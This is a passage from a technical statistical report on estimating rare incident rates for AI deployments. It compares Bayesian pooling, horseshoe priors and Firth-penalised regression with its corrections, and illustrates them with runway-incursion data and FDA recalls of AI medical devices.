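Here α is the log of the typical rate, x holds the other predictors, and u is how far the category departs from what those predictors suggest. The standard deviation σ measures how much the categories differ. If σ is 1, a category one standard deviation above the typical rate has 2.7 times that rate.

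This is the normal prior from the previous section, with its centre and width estimated instead of fixed. If the estimates were a typical rate of 0.2% and a σ of 1, B's most probable rate would be 0.91 times the typical rate and C's would be 0.17 times, almost the same as before. A fully Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on σ, so the interval for every category reflects the uncertainty about σ.

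### Are agents like text assistants?

Both models treat the categories as exchangeable. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) explains this assumption as a belief that, before seeing the data, one can't tell from the labels which effects are likely to be large. The categories may have very different risks, as long as the analyst couldn't have guessed beforehand which were riskier.

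An analyst might have records on many kinds of text assistant, such as translators and summarisers. Their incident rates average 0.02% and are fairly similar, so a = 2 and b = 10,000. The analyst adds a new kind of autonomous agent that can make payments and delete files. It has 200 deployments and no incidents.

The pooled estimate for the agent is 2/10,200, or 0.02%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.05%. The agent's own record only rules out rates above about 1.5%. If its true rate were 1%, it would have a 13% chance of no incidents in 200 deployments. If it then had ten incidents by its 1,000th deployment, the estimate with a and b unchanged would be 12/11,000, or 0.11%, about a ninth of the true rate. Refitting a and b with the agent included would reduce the pull toward the other categories' rate, but only after the incidents had happened.

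The pull is strong because the text assistants resemble one another, which makes b large. The model then applies the same b to the agent, which works differently. Anyone asked beforehand would have named the agent as the category most likely to differ, so the label was informative and the assumption was false from the start.

The same problem arises in medicine in basket trials, which test one drug in several groups of patients. In simulations, *A Clustering Approach for Basket Trials Based on Treatment Response Trajectories* (2025) found that a fully exchangeable model had the intended false positive rate of 5% when all the groups responded alike, but a higher rate when they did not.

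The usual remedy is to let the centre of the distribution depend on features of the category. *3 new priors you can't do without, for coefficients and variance parameters* describes a model in which group averages follow a regression on group-level predictors. For AI deployments, u could follow a normal distribution with mean γ × autonomy. The analyst then only has to assume that categories with the same autonomy are exchangeable, which is much easier to believe.

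This works if several autonomous categories have records. If the new agent is the only one, the data cannot separate γ from the agent's own u, and with no incidents the likelihood again keeps rising as γ falls. The separation problem now affects γ, so the answer depends on the prior for γ. For instance, if the analyst gives the agent's total difference from the assistants a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 on the log scale, the upper limit rises from 0.05% to about 0.25%. This better reflects the uncertainty, though it is still below the 1% in the example.

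Another remedy, EXNEX (exchangeable/non-exchangeable), gives each category some probability of following the shared distribution and some probability of following a separate prior of its own. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (2025) recommends a version of it when researchers don't know beforehand which groups are alike. EXNEX has limits even where data are fairly plentiful. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) found better performance on average, but worse performance in a few scenarios where some groups needed a low dose and others a high one, because borrowing pulled the choice of dose towards the middle.

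EXNEX helps little when a category has no recorded incidents. If the agent starts with a 50% chance of belonging with the text assistants, and its separate prior is the wide one just described, its 200 deployments without an incident raise that chance only to 54%. The record can't show that the agent is different until the agent has incidents, so the starting probability is another prior that the analyst has to defend.

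### Too few categories to measure the spread

The variation between categories is hard to estimate from only a few categories. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that in the basic normal model, a uniform prior on σ, the standard deviation between groups, needs at least three groups to give a usable posterior. With one or two groups, σ is in effect estimated as infinite, and the groups are not pooled. Even with four or five groups, he worries that the estimate of σ will be too high. The data can also never rule out a σ of zero.

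For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommends a half-t prior (the positive half of a t distribution), such as the half-Cauchy. In a 2018 post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, he favours a half-normal prior with scale 1. He also warns against an older default, the inverse-gamma prior on σ², which analysts had treated as uninformative. In a study of test coaching at eight schools, an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1 gave lower estimates of σ and pooled the schools more strongly than a uniform prior did.

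Wolbers and colleagues show how much this choice can matter in a lymphoma trial. The low-risk group had only 40 events, and its ordinary hazard ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm. With partial pooling across risk groups, the same data gave 0.89, 0.78 or 0.72, depending on the scale of the half-normal prior, and all three suggest benefit.

CSET's coding has three levels of autonomy, so an analyst who pools across them has to estimate their spread, σ, from three numbers. The prior on σ will largely determine the result, and the estimate for C is especially sensitive to that prior's width. Pooling across seventeen sectors is better, although sectors with almost no incidents add little information. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) has at least 100 sites and reports that the variation between them is well identified.

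Adding features to a model that pools information can also shift its overall estimate unexpectedly. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many people in Melbourne had coronavirus antibodies from 4,799 blood samples, 77 of them positive. The estimate kept falling as features such as postcode and age group were added. Because the priors on the coefficients were weak, each addition increased the pooling. This changed the model's estimate of how often the test gave false positives, which lowered the estimated prevalence. The decline disappeared when test error was left out of the model. An analyst who estimates false incident reports and incident risk in one model could have the same problem. Simulating data from the priors before fitting the model would help to reveal it.

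### Many features, few that matter

A model of AI incidents could have thirty candidate features once it includes sectors, autonomy, user types and some combinations. The analyst may expect only a few to matter without knowing which. Using the same normal prior for every coefficient works badly here, because a σ large enough for the real effects leaves a lot of noise in the other estimates, and a small σ shrinks the real effects along with the noise.

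The horseshoe prior gives each coefficient its own scale:

βⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²λⱼ²).

The global scale τ shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. The local scales λⱼ come from a half-Cauchy distribution, whose long tail allows a few of them to be very large, so the corresponding coefficients are hardly shrunk. The horseshoe prior is named after the U-shaped distribution it can imply for the amount of shrinkage, with most coefficients shrunk almost completely or hardly at all.

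A coefficient that escapes has almost nothing to restrain it, which is a serious fault when a category has no incidents. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, simulated 30 observations with 100 features, one of which separated the outcomes by itself. Its posterior mean did not exist, for the same reason as under a Cauchy prior. Their regularised horseshoe replaces λⱼ² with

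c²λⱼ² / (c² + τ²λⱼ²).

Small coefficients behave as before, while large ones roughly follow a normal distribution, called the slab, with standard deviation c. Piironen and Vehtari usually give c a prior too. A common choice of prior makes the slab a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.

They also give a way to choose τ from a guess, p₀, at how many of the D features are relevant. The prior for τ should be centred around the scale

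τ₀ = p₀/(D − p₀) × s/√n,

where n is the number of observations and s is the noise level. For logistic regression they replace s² with 1/(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the share of observations with the outcome. When incidents are rare, s/√n is almost exactly one divided by the square root of the number of incidents. With 20 incidents, 30 features and a guess of five relevant ones, τ₀ is 5/25 × 0.224, or 0.045. Adding thousands of deployments without incidents would leave it unchanged.

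For a similar setting, τ₀ = 0.03, Wolbers and colleagues calculated that half of the coefficients are smaller than 0.02 in size (an odds ratio within about 2% of 1) and one in twenty is larger than 0.68 (at least a doubling or halving of the odds). They advise caution with the formula because it assumes uncorrelated predictors with equal variance, and they suggest choosing τ₀ by the effect sizes it implies. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, guessed that five features were relevant and also tried ten and fifteen.

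Rescaling the features to equal variance would make the slab far too weak for rare categories like B, and it does the same to a fixed normal prior. It is better to keep the 0 and 1 coding and use simulation to check what effects the prior implies.

The horseshoe can shrink a real effect too heavily when few events support it. Piironen and Vehtari simulated 400 coefficients, of which 20 were real and equally large. Errors peaked when the real coefficients were about 3.5 standard errors from zero, and below that the prior shrank them too heavily. The corresponding threshold for 30 coefficients is about 2.6. A category with three incidents where we would expect one is 1.9 standard errors from no effect, so even if its risk is three times the average, the model will probably estimate almost no difference. Among the empty categories, B's estimate would stay close to the average. C is about four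 standard errors away and could avoid this heavy shrinkage, in which case the slab would determine how low its estimated risk is.

The choice between the horseshoe and normal pooling depends on how many real effects there are. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) compared the two in simulations. When only a few areas differed from the rest, the horseshoe cut the mean squared error to 42% of the unpooled figure, while normal pooling cut it to 66%. When many areas differed, normal pooling was slightly better.

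Wolbers and colleagues simulated a drug trial with 247 events in which the treatment worked everywhere except in one subgroup, about 30% of the patients. With a horseshoe prior across all 25 subgroups, the 95% intervals for that subgroup contained the true effect in only 73% to 81% of simulations. Normal priors that pooled within one feature at a time raised this to 82% to 93%. The horseshoe prior may not be the cause of the low coverage, since a normal prior across all 25 subgroups did even worse. Pooling across features requires a stronger assumption. For AI deployments, it would treat the effect of working in finance as exchangeable with the effect of acting without human approval. All the pooled methods still identified the exception more often than the unpooled estimates did, in 62% to 67% of simulations compared with 51%.

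The horseshoe prior also has difficulty with correlated features. If nearly all hospital systems require human approval, the prior favours explanations in which either hospital use or human approval matters, but not both, and it may give little basis for choosing between the two.

### Runway incursions at 565 airports

Analysts know the exposure at American airports with control towers because the towers count take-offs and landings. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway or in its protected area. In *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, Kolomiiets (2026) analysed 27,079 incursions at 565 of these airports from fiscal year 2008 to 2024. The airports had 919.7 million take-offs and landings in that period, so the overall rate was 29.4 incursions per million. Kolomiiets runs the aviation data platform that supplied the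 incursion records, but he released the data and code.

The model differs from the regression described above mainly in adding terms for each year and replacing the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which allows counts to vary more. The offset is the log of operations, and each airport has a normally distributed effect. The estimated σ of these effects was 1.05, so an airport one standard deviation above the average has about 2.8 times the average rate.

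Fifty of the airports had no recorded incursion in 17 years, and 41% of the yearly counts were zero. Kolomiiets tested whether these zeros needed a separate explanation by adding a process that produces extra zeros, but this did not improve the model. Low rates and limited traffic were enough to explain the zeros, so a category with no recorded incidents is not necessarily a special case.

Shrinkage was strongest at the quietest airports, where one or two events largely determine the raw rate. Branson had 21 incursions in about 110,000 operations, and its rate fell from roughly 190 per million to 171. North Las Vegas had 271 in 2.74 million, and its rate fell only from 99 to 98. For an airport with no incursions, a rough calculation from the published estimates, starting from a typical rate of 14.3 per million at small airports, suggests that the most probable rate would be about 7 per million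 after 100,000 operations and about 2 after a million.

The airport rankings are quite uncertain. The 90% interval for the median airport's rank spans 134 places. Kolomiiets found 199 airports that each had at least a 90% probability of exceeding the median rate and 209 that each had at least a 90% probability of falling below it, leaving 157 unclear. Airports at the extremes were easier to rank. Joplin, which had the highest rate, had a rank interval of only four places. Airports' incursion rates had almost no correlation with the severity of their incursions, so a high rate was little indication of danger.

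With 565 groups, the prior on σ hardly mattered. Doubling its scale changed the status of two airports on the list of 199, and halving it changed one. The definition of exposure mattered far more. When Kolomiiets left out local flights, mostly training circuits, 66 airports joined or left the list. He also found that doubling an airport's operations increases incursions by only about 60% to 78%. Dividing by operations therefore makes busy airports look safer than they are and quiet ones more dangerous, and pooling does not correct this.

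## Estimating an effect and predicting a risk are different tasks

Kolomiiets estimated an incursion rate for each airport, which an analyst could multiply by next year's traffic to forecast incursions. A regression with Firth's penalty is less suited to forecasting because its predicted risks can be clearly too high even when its coefficients are nearly unbiased.

In a category where we expect ten incidents, adding half an incident to the observed count corrects the average logarithm of the count but raises the average count to 10.5, which is 5% too high. The logarithm is nonlinear, so no single adjustment corrects both averages. Regression coefficients are on the logarithmic scale and predicted risks are not, so reducing bias in one tends to create bias in the other.

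Puhr and colleagues use an example of 105 people to show that Firth's penalty can make the average predicted risk too high. Five of the 100 people without a risk factor have the event, as does one of the five with it. Maximum likelihood predicts a risk of 5% for the first group and 20% for the second. The average across all 105 people is 5.71%, which equals the observed share. With Firth's penalty, the predictions rise to 5.44% and 25%, and the average rises to 6.38%, which is 11.6% above the observed share.

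They also give an approximation for the average predicted risk with k events, N observations and p predictors:

(k + (p + 1)/2) / (N + p + 1).

This is the share of events once the imaginary records are included. It is only approximate for the real records. In the example, it gives 7/107, or 6.5%. When incidents are rare, the predicted total is too high by a fraction of about (p + 1)/(2k), where p is the number of predictors and k is the number of incidents. The number of deployments hardly affects this error. In the model with CSET's sectors and autonomy levels, the penalty adds 9.5 incidents, so the model would predict about 29.5 if 20 were recorded, and adding ten thousand incident-free deployments would not correct the excess.

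### Two corrections

Puhr and colleagues propose two ways to make the predicted total match the observed one. The simpler is FLIC, Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction:

1. Fit the model with Firth's penalty.
2. For each real deployment, add up the coefficients times the predictor values, leaving out the intercept.
3. Fit an ordinary logistic regression with this sum as an offset, so that the intercept is the only thing left to estimate.
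4. Put the new intercept in place of the old one and keep every other coefficient.

FLAC, the version with an added covariate, changes the coefficients too:

1. Fit the model with Firth's penalty and record each deployment's leverage, h.
2. Stack three copies of the data: the real records with weight 1, the same records with weight h/2, and the records with their outcomes reversed, also with weight h/2.
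3. Add an indicator that is 0 for the real records and 1 for the other two copies.
4. Fit the stacked data by maximum likelihood, and set the indicator to 0 when predicting.

Without the indicator, step 4 would just return Firth's estimates. In the example with 105 people, the methods give:

| Method | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Average risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
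| Maximum likelihood | 5.00% | 20.00% | 5.71% | 4.75 |
| Firth | 5.44% | 25.00% | 6.38% | 5.79 |
| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.82% | 5.71% | 5.79 |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.83% | 5.71% | 3.72 |

FLIC and FLAC give the same average predicted risk but different predictions for the small group, and the difference is much larger for a category with no incidents.

### Why FLIC and FLAC disagree about B

In the comparison of B with A, FLIC lowers B's predicted risk from 0.98% to 0.93% and A's from 0.205% to 0.195%. The odds ratio stays at 4.8 because FLIC changes only the intercept. With FLAC, B's predicted risk is 0.12% and the odds ratio is 0.61.

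In both methods, the penalty adds half an incident to B, so the expected incidents in B's 50 real deployments and one imaginary deployment must add up to one half. Under Firth's penalty, the imaginary deployment has the same risk as the real ones, about 1%, so the real deployments account for nearly all of the half incident. FLAC's indicator lets the imaginary deployment have a different risk, estimated at 44%. That leaves 0.06 expected incidents for the 50 real deployments, a risk of 0.12% each.

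The same sum explains why adding C to the model lowers B's FLAC estimate. The imaginary deployments must have an average risk of 50%. Their risk is low in C, so it must be higher in A and B. In B it rises to 48%, which leaves only about 0.016 incidents for the real deployments and gives an odds ratio of 0.16.

We can also calculate each method's average prediction for B if B's true risk is 0.2%, the same as A's, again holding A's incidents fixed at 20.

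| Method | Predicted risk if B has no incidents | Predicted risk if B has one | Average over all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| Firth | 0.98% | 2.9% | 1.18% |
| FLIC | 0.93% | 2.8% | 1.12% |
| FLAC | 0.12% | 1.5% | 0.27% |

Maximum likelihood's predictions average exactly the true risk, but they are zero nine times in ten and at least 2% otherwise, so an unbiased prediction isn't necessarily usable. Firth's average prediction is nearly six times the true risk, and FLIC's is barely better. FLAC does well here partly because B resembles A. But if B's true risk were 1%, five times A's, FLAC would still be closer on average, predicting about 0.87% compared with Firth's 1.96%.

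### How the methods compared in simulations

Puhr and colleagues tested the corrections in 45 scenarios with 1,000 data sets each. Every data set had 500, 1,400 or 3,000 observations and ten predictors, which included continuous, yes-or-no and ordered variables. Events occurred in 1% to 10% of cases, and every scenario had more than 20 expected events. The predictors had no effect, a moderate effect or a strong effect. The comparison included log-F(1,1) and Cauchy priors, and ridge regression with a penalty tuned by Akaike's information criterion.

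Firth's average predicted risk was up to 19.4% too high. The worst case had 500 observations, about 25 events and predictors with no effect. The approximation above also gives 19.4% for this case. The error was below 0.3% with the Cauchy prior, which barely penalises the intercept. Log-F and ridge do not penalise the intercept, so their error was zero by construction.

The scenario closest to AI incident data had 3,000 observations, a 1% event rate and moderate effects. Errors in the table are root mean squared errors, and coefficients are per standard deviation of the predictor. The calibration slope, ideally 1, describes how steeply outcomes in new data rise with the predictions. A slope below 1 means that low predictions are too low and high ones too high.

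| Method | Average bias of coefficients | Error of coefficients | Error of predicted risks (percentage points) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Firth | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| FLIC | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| FLAC | 0.020 | 0.203 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| log-F(1,1) | 0.012 | 0.214 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Cauchy | 0.016 | 0.206 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
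| Tuned ridge | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.60 | 1.35 |

Firth's penalty gives the least biased coefficients here but the worst predicted risks, worse even than maximum likelihood's. Ridge gives by far the most biased coefficients and the smallest prediction errors. None of the methods comes close to a slope of 1, which is about what one should expect from ten predictors and 30 events. Of all 45 scenarios, ridge had the smallest prediction error in 44, while Firth's coefficients were the least biased in 28 of the 36 where the predictors had an effect.

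Puhr and colleagues recommend ridge if the analyst needs only accurate estimates, and FLAC or the Cauchy prior if the analyst also needs valid intervals. They slightly prefer FLAC because recoding the predictors does not change its predictions.

I would not carry the ridge recommendation over to categories with no incidents.

The simulations hardly tested categories with no recorded incidents, because at most four data sets per scenario showed separation, and Puhr and colleagues excluded those. Šinkovec and colleagues simulated 500 data sets in which one category was often empty. Tuned ridge had a median calibration slope of 0.07 in new data, with the middle half between 0.07 and 18.4. FLIC had a median of 0.77, with the middle half between 0.53 and 1.77. A normal prior fixed in advance did slightly better, with a median of 0.82.

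Part of the problem with ridge may be that all the coefficients share a single penalty. In *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025) gave each coefficient its own penalty, with a half-Cauchy prior on its scale. In their logistic simulations, this could improve calibration over a shared penalty, and it predicted more accurately than Firth's method.

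### Counts with exposure

In Poisson regression, Firth's penalty raises the predicted total above the observed total by exactly half an incident for each coefficient, including the intercept. The Austrian coronavirus tests recorded six infections across three occupations, so the model has three coefficients and predicts 7.5 infections, 25% more than observed.

Joshi and colleagues adapted both corrections to Poisson regression and found that the two become a single method there, which they call FLAC. They simulated 81 scenarios with 10,000 data sets each, using 2, 5 or 10 predictors and 3, 5 or 10 expected events per predictor. The true rate ratio for a characteristic shared by a tenth of the observations ranged from 1/16 to 16. FLAC and a weak normal prior predicted best throughout, and Firth's uncorrected penalty predicted worst. For strongly protective characteristics, Firth's intervals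 also missed the true effect too often, because their lower limits were too high. The normal prior's intervals were generally better.

In the dental implant data, the model with Firth's penalty predicted 39.5 bleeding complications, but 37 had occurred. FLAC restored the total to 37 and lowered the predicted risk for a 70-year-old non-smoker with diabetes from 21.0% to 19.7%. The rate ratio for light smokers (the category with no events) relative to non-smokers stayed at 0.147.

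The correction therefore no longer removes the reversal for B. In the logistic version, the imaginary records contain half an incident and half a non-incident in each category, so by themselves they imply equal risks. The Poisson version spreads each imaginary half incident over the category's full exposure, which is 50 deployments for B and 10,000 for A, so the imaginary records alone give B 200 times A's rate. The same 10,050 deployments give B an odds ratio of 0.61 with logistic FLAC and a rate ratio of 4.9 with Poisson FLAC, even though the two models are almost identical when incidents are this rare. An analyst with counts and exposure should use a prior on the rate ratio or partial pooling for a category like B.

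### Averaging predictions over a population

Sometimes the analyst wants to know how much risk would change if every deployment had a certain feature, such as human approval. Regression standardisation estimates this by predicting each deployment's risk with and without the feature, then comparing the average predictions. Errors in the predicted risks directly affect the estimate.

Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026), in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, examined 2,717 joint operations in Japan, 15 of which led to an infection. Only six smokers were in the group with more severe illness, and one of them had an infection. Firth's penalty raises the risk in that cell from 16.7% to 21.4%, and standardisation then applies the figure to all 114 patients in the group. The estimates for the whole population were:

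| Method | Risk if all smoked | Risk if none smoked | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.71% | 0.48% | 1.24 |
| Firth | 2.16% | 0.51% | 1.65 |
| FLIC | 1.95% | 0.46% | 1.49 |
| FLAC | 1.47% | 0.49% | 0.98 |

With a longer list of confounders, maximum likelihood failed. Firth's penalty gave estimated risks of 2.5% for smokers and 0.8% for non-smokers, so even the lower estimate exceeded the 0.55% observed among all the patients. FLAC gave 1.3% for smokers and 0.5% for non-smokers.

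Hashibe and colleagues then simulated samples of 500 and 2,500 with ten confounders, repeating each setting 1,000 times. At an event rate of 0.5%, with 2,500 observations and correlated confounders, Firth's standardised risks were 50% to 95% too high. A quick calculation gives a similar figure, because the model has 12 coefficients and the penalty therefore adds six events to an expected 12.5, an increase of 48%. FLIC and FLAC had smaller errors. Maximum likelihood was off by 10% to 45%, but that figure leaves out the 83% to 90% of data sets in which it failed. The bias in the log risk ratio was at most 3%, because the penalty inflated both risks by similar proportions. Firth's penalty is therefore much less of a problem for an analyst who wants only a ratio, as long as no category is as sparse as B.

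Correcting the average predicted risk does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the difference between groups. Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials*, used FLIC for standardisation in simulated trials with 30 to 150 participants and a 20% response rate in the control group. When the treatment worked, FLIC underestimated the difference between the groups, while the other methods were approximately unbiased. But FLIC had the smallest overall error, and its intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time.

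### The average risk under a prior

A Bayesian analyst must also choose between the risk at the most probable coefficients and the average risk over the whole posterior. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, argue for the average when the prediction will guide a decision. The expected benefit of a precaution increases linearly with the risk, so the average risk determines whether the precaution is worthwhile.

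The choice matters for B. Under the normal prior with standard deviation 1, B's most probable odds ratio is 0.91, which gives a risk of 0.18%. Its average risk is 0.27%, because the posterior gives some probability to risks of 1% or more. Under the log-F(1,1) prior, the corresponding risks are 0.15% and 0.29%. If a company required human approval above a risk of 0.25%, B would be exempt if the company used the most probable value but not if it used the average. In the same analysis, B's most probable odds ratio can therefore be slightly below 1 even though its expected number of incidents is higher than A's rate implies.

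Averaging adds to the upward bias from Firth's penalty, because both raise small predicted risks. Puhr and colleagues tested a method by King and Zeng that averages Firth's predictions in this way. Its average predicted risk was up to 38.8% too high, twice the error of Firth's method alone.

### Checking calibration without incidents

The usual check compares predicted risks with observed frequencies. In B, Firth's penalty predicts 0.49 incidents and FLAC predicts 0.06. The probability of seeing no incidents is 61% under Firth's and 94% under FLAC, so B's record is compatible with both. About 300 further deployments without an incident would be good evidence against Firth's 0.98% risk, and about 2,500 would be good evidence against FLAC's 0.12%.

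Prediction scores do not solve this problem. If the test data for a category contain no incidents, every standard score favours a prediction of exactly zero, as cross-validation did when used to tune ridge regression.

Checking many small categories together is more informative. Suppose A again has 20 incidents in 10,000 deployments, and 40 other categories have 50 deployments each and the same true risk as A. We would expect four incidents across these 40 categories. Suppose four of them have one incident each, the other 36 have none, and the model has a separate coefficient for every category.

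| | Category A | The 40 small categories |
|---|---|---|
| Observed incidents | 20 | 4 |
| Predicted by Firth | 20.5 | 23.5 |
| Predicted by FLIC | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| Predicted by FLAC | 19.9 | 4.1 |

FLIC predicts the right total of 24 incidents, so checking only the total would not reveal that it moves almost nine of A's incidents to the small categories. The analyst should define the group by its number of deployments before looking at the incidents, because any prediction above zero would look too high for a group made up only of categories with no recorded incidents.

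A fairer test uses deployments outside the data the model was fitted to, such as those of the following year. If analysts split existing data instead, they should keep related records on the same side of the split. *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors*, a study of online reactions to a typhoon in China, kept all comments on the same video together when it tested FLIC models of rare behaviours, and found that the models' calibration was limited. An analyst of AI deployments could likewise keep together all the systems that run one vendor's model.

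With enough incidents overall, the analyst can also draw a calibration belt, which is a confidence band around the curve of observed against predicted risk. *Improving hospital quality risk-adjustment models using interactions* used belts to check its models, including one fitted with Firth's method for a very rare hospital complication. A belt doesn't require sorting predictions into bins, many of which would contain no incidents. But it still pools deployments with similar predicted risks, so it can look good overall even if the prediction for B is badly wrong.

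## What studies of AI systems found when they used these methods

AI medical devices are one of the few areas where an analyst can list the deployments that had no incident. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and a separate database records recalls. The list gives only a rough measure of exposure, because it counts products and not the hospitals or patients that use them. A recall is a decision to correct or withdraw a product, which is not quite the same as harm.

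### Two estimates of the effect of missing evidence

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression for whether a device had any recall. The odds ratio was 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation and 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6) for devices from publicly traded companies. The model also adjusted for clearance year and medical specialty.

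Ren and colleagues studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by the end of August 2024. They used a Bayesian survival model, which estimates how soon recalls follow authorisation and allows for the shorter history of newer devices. Its horseshoe prior shrinks most effects almost to zero and leaves a few large ones nearly unchanged. The estimated recall rate for devices with missing information about a clinical study was 1.39 times the rate for devices of the same age with a reported study (hazard ratio 1.39, interval 0.84 to 3.52).

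The prior alone cannot explain the gap, so we cannot conclude that it corrected an inflated 2.8. In Ren and colleagues' counts, 2.6% of the devices with a study had a recall, compared with 7.2% of those with missing information and 7.8% of those with no study. The crude odds ratios relative to devices with a study are 2.9 and 3.2, so the raw association in their data is about as strong as the one Lee and colleagues reported.

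A prior would also have changed the earlier estimate only a little. Judging by its interval, the log odds ratio for lack of validation is about 3.7 standard errors from zero. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 would lower the odds ratio from 2.8 to about 2.6. Even a horseshoe prior on 30 coefficients heavily shrinks only estimates within about 2.6 standard errors of zero. In Ren and colleagues' data, the crude effect of missing information is 2.7 standard errors from zero, close to that threshold, so the prior probably caused some of the shrinkage.

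The studies also differ in their outcomes and covariates. A hazard ratio and an odds ratio are similar when few devices have recalls, so the choice of ratio matters less than which recalls the researchers counted. Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices on a list only 47 devices longer, perhaps because they searched three months later or used a broader definition. They adjusted for company type, which is not among the characteristics Ren and colleagues list. The survival model instead adjusted for whether the product was software alone or came with hardware. Recalls affected 12.1% of the products with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

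The most important difference is probably that Ren and colleagues adjusted for safety problems reported after the device was authorised. One variable records whether a device appeared in the FDA's adverse event database, in a collection of European manufacturers' safety notices, in both or in neither. Twenty others record kinds of problem, such as faulty output or misuse. If weak validation leads to malfunctions, which lead to reports and then to a recall, adjusting for the reports removes part of the effect of weak validation. Some reports may also have appeared after the recall, and a safety notice may concern the same fault as the recall.

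A regulator deciding what to require before launch doesn't have those later reports, so the model with fewer covariates fits the regulator's question better. The two results are also compatible, because the interval around 1.39 includes 2.8. Someone would have to refit the survival model with a different prior, and then again without the later reports, to find out how much the prior contributed.

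### The 80% threshold

Ren and colleagues reported an increased risk when the posterior probability that a hazard ratio was above 1 was at least 80%, and a protective effect when the probability that it was below 1 was at least 80%. This standard is weak because, with a flat prior and no true effect, a coefficient would meet it in one direction or the other in about 40% of samples. The horseshoe prior lowers that figure by moving the posterior probabilities for weak effects towards 50%, but nobody has calculated by how much for these data.

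Eleven associations in the paper's results met the 80% probability standard, and for nine of them, including missing study information, the 95% interval includes 1. The explicit absence of a study is not among the eleven, although its crude recall rate was slightly higher than the rate for missing information. An 80% probability may be enough to decide which devices to inspect first, but it is weak evidence for the paper's main finding that missing information raises the likelihood of recall.

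The model gave hazard ratios of 0.45 and 0.55 for the temperature and labelling problem codes, which makes both look protective, even though devices with these problems were recalled more often than devices without them. Of the ten devices with reported temperature problems, one had a recall (10%), compared with 4.7% of devices without such a report. Of the nine with labelling problems, two had recalls (22%), compared with 4.6%. Of the 77 devices with a report or notice in either database, 21 had recalls (27%), so devices with these two problems were recalled less often than other devices with reports, but not less often than devices with no reports.

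For a typical device with a clinical study, the model predicts a 3.69% chance of recall within a year if nobody has reported a problem. If the FDA's database contains a temperature problem, the prediction falls to 1.69%. The interval for that second prediction runs from 0.08% to 10.35%, so the data don't really support a reduction. A reader who saw only the point estimates would conclude that a temperature problem makes a device safer.

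Ren and colleagues checked one setting of the prior by comparing how well the model fitted the data when they assumed 5, 10 or 15 relevant features. They found little difference and kept 5, although with 35 coefficients, for example, moving from 5 to 15 makes the prior's overall scale 4.5 times as large. The similar fit means the data gave little basis for choosing between the priors, but the hazard ratios may still have differed. The article does not give them for the other two settings, and readers need them to judge an effect that rests on one or two recalled devices.

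### Implants under four priors

Two of the six implanted devices had recalls, compared with 41 of the other 897. The odds ratios below were calculated for this report from Ren and colleagues' counts, with no other covariates, and are not results from their model.

| Method | Odds ratio for implants |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 10.4 |
| Firth | 11.5 |
| log-F(1,1) | 7.6 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 3.2 |

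Firth's penalty makes the estimated effect larger, because adding one half to each count raises the odds for implants by 11% and the odds for the 897 other devices by only 1%. An analyst who used the penalty to shrink a suspiciously large estimate would increase it instead.

All four methods estimate an effect in the same direction, and if implants had the average recall rate, the chance of at least two recalls among six implants would be only about 3%. But the size of the estimated effect depends mostly on choices made in the analysis. Firth's profile interval runs from about 2 to about 50, and reclassifying one recalled implant as a non-implant would halve the maximum likelihood estimate to 5.1. In the full survival model, the implant effect is not among those that met even the 80% standard.

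### The categories that had no recalls

The list that Ren and colleagues used came from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). Some categories in that list had no recalls, but Ren and colleagues' table of device characteristics doesn't show any of them separately. The table includes the 33 devices from Canadian applicants, none of which were recalled, under North America. The counts also show that the nine anaesthesiology devices and ten ophthalmic devices, none of them recalled, were grouped with "other" specialties. That group had one of the higher recall rates, at 8.1% of devices, nearly twice the rate for radiology.

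To limit sparsity, the researchers also dropped any problem code reported for five or fewer devices, which left 20 of the 27. This removed the codes for which a prior matters most. Every remaining code had at least one recalled device, so the study, one of the closest applications of these methods to AI incident risk, did not test the horseshoe prior on any category with no events.

The counts in Windecker and colleagues allow simpler methods to be tried on those categories. These calculations are again new and use no covariates. The reference category is radiology for the specialties, American applicants for Canada, and, for the other two routes to market, the FDA's usual 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an existing device. "De novo" is the route for devices with no close predecessor.

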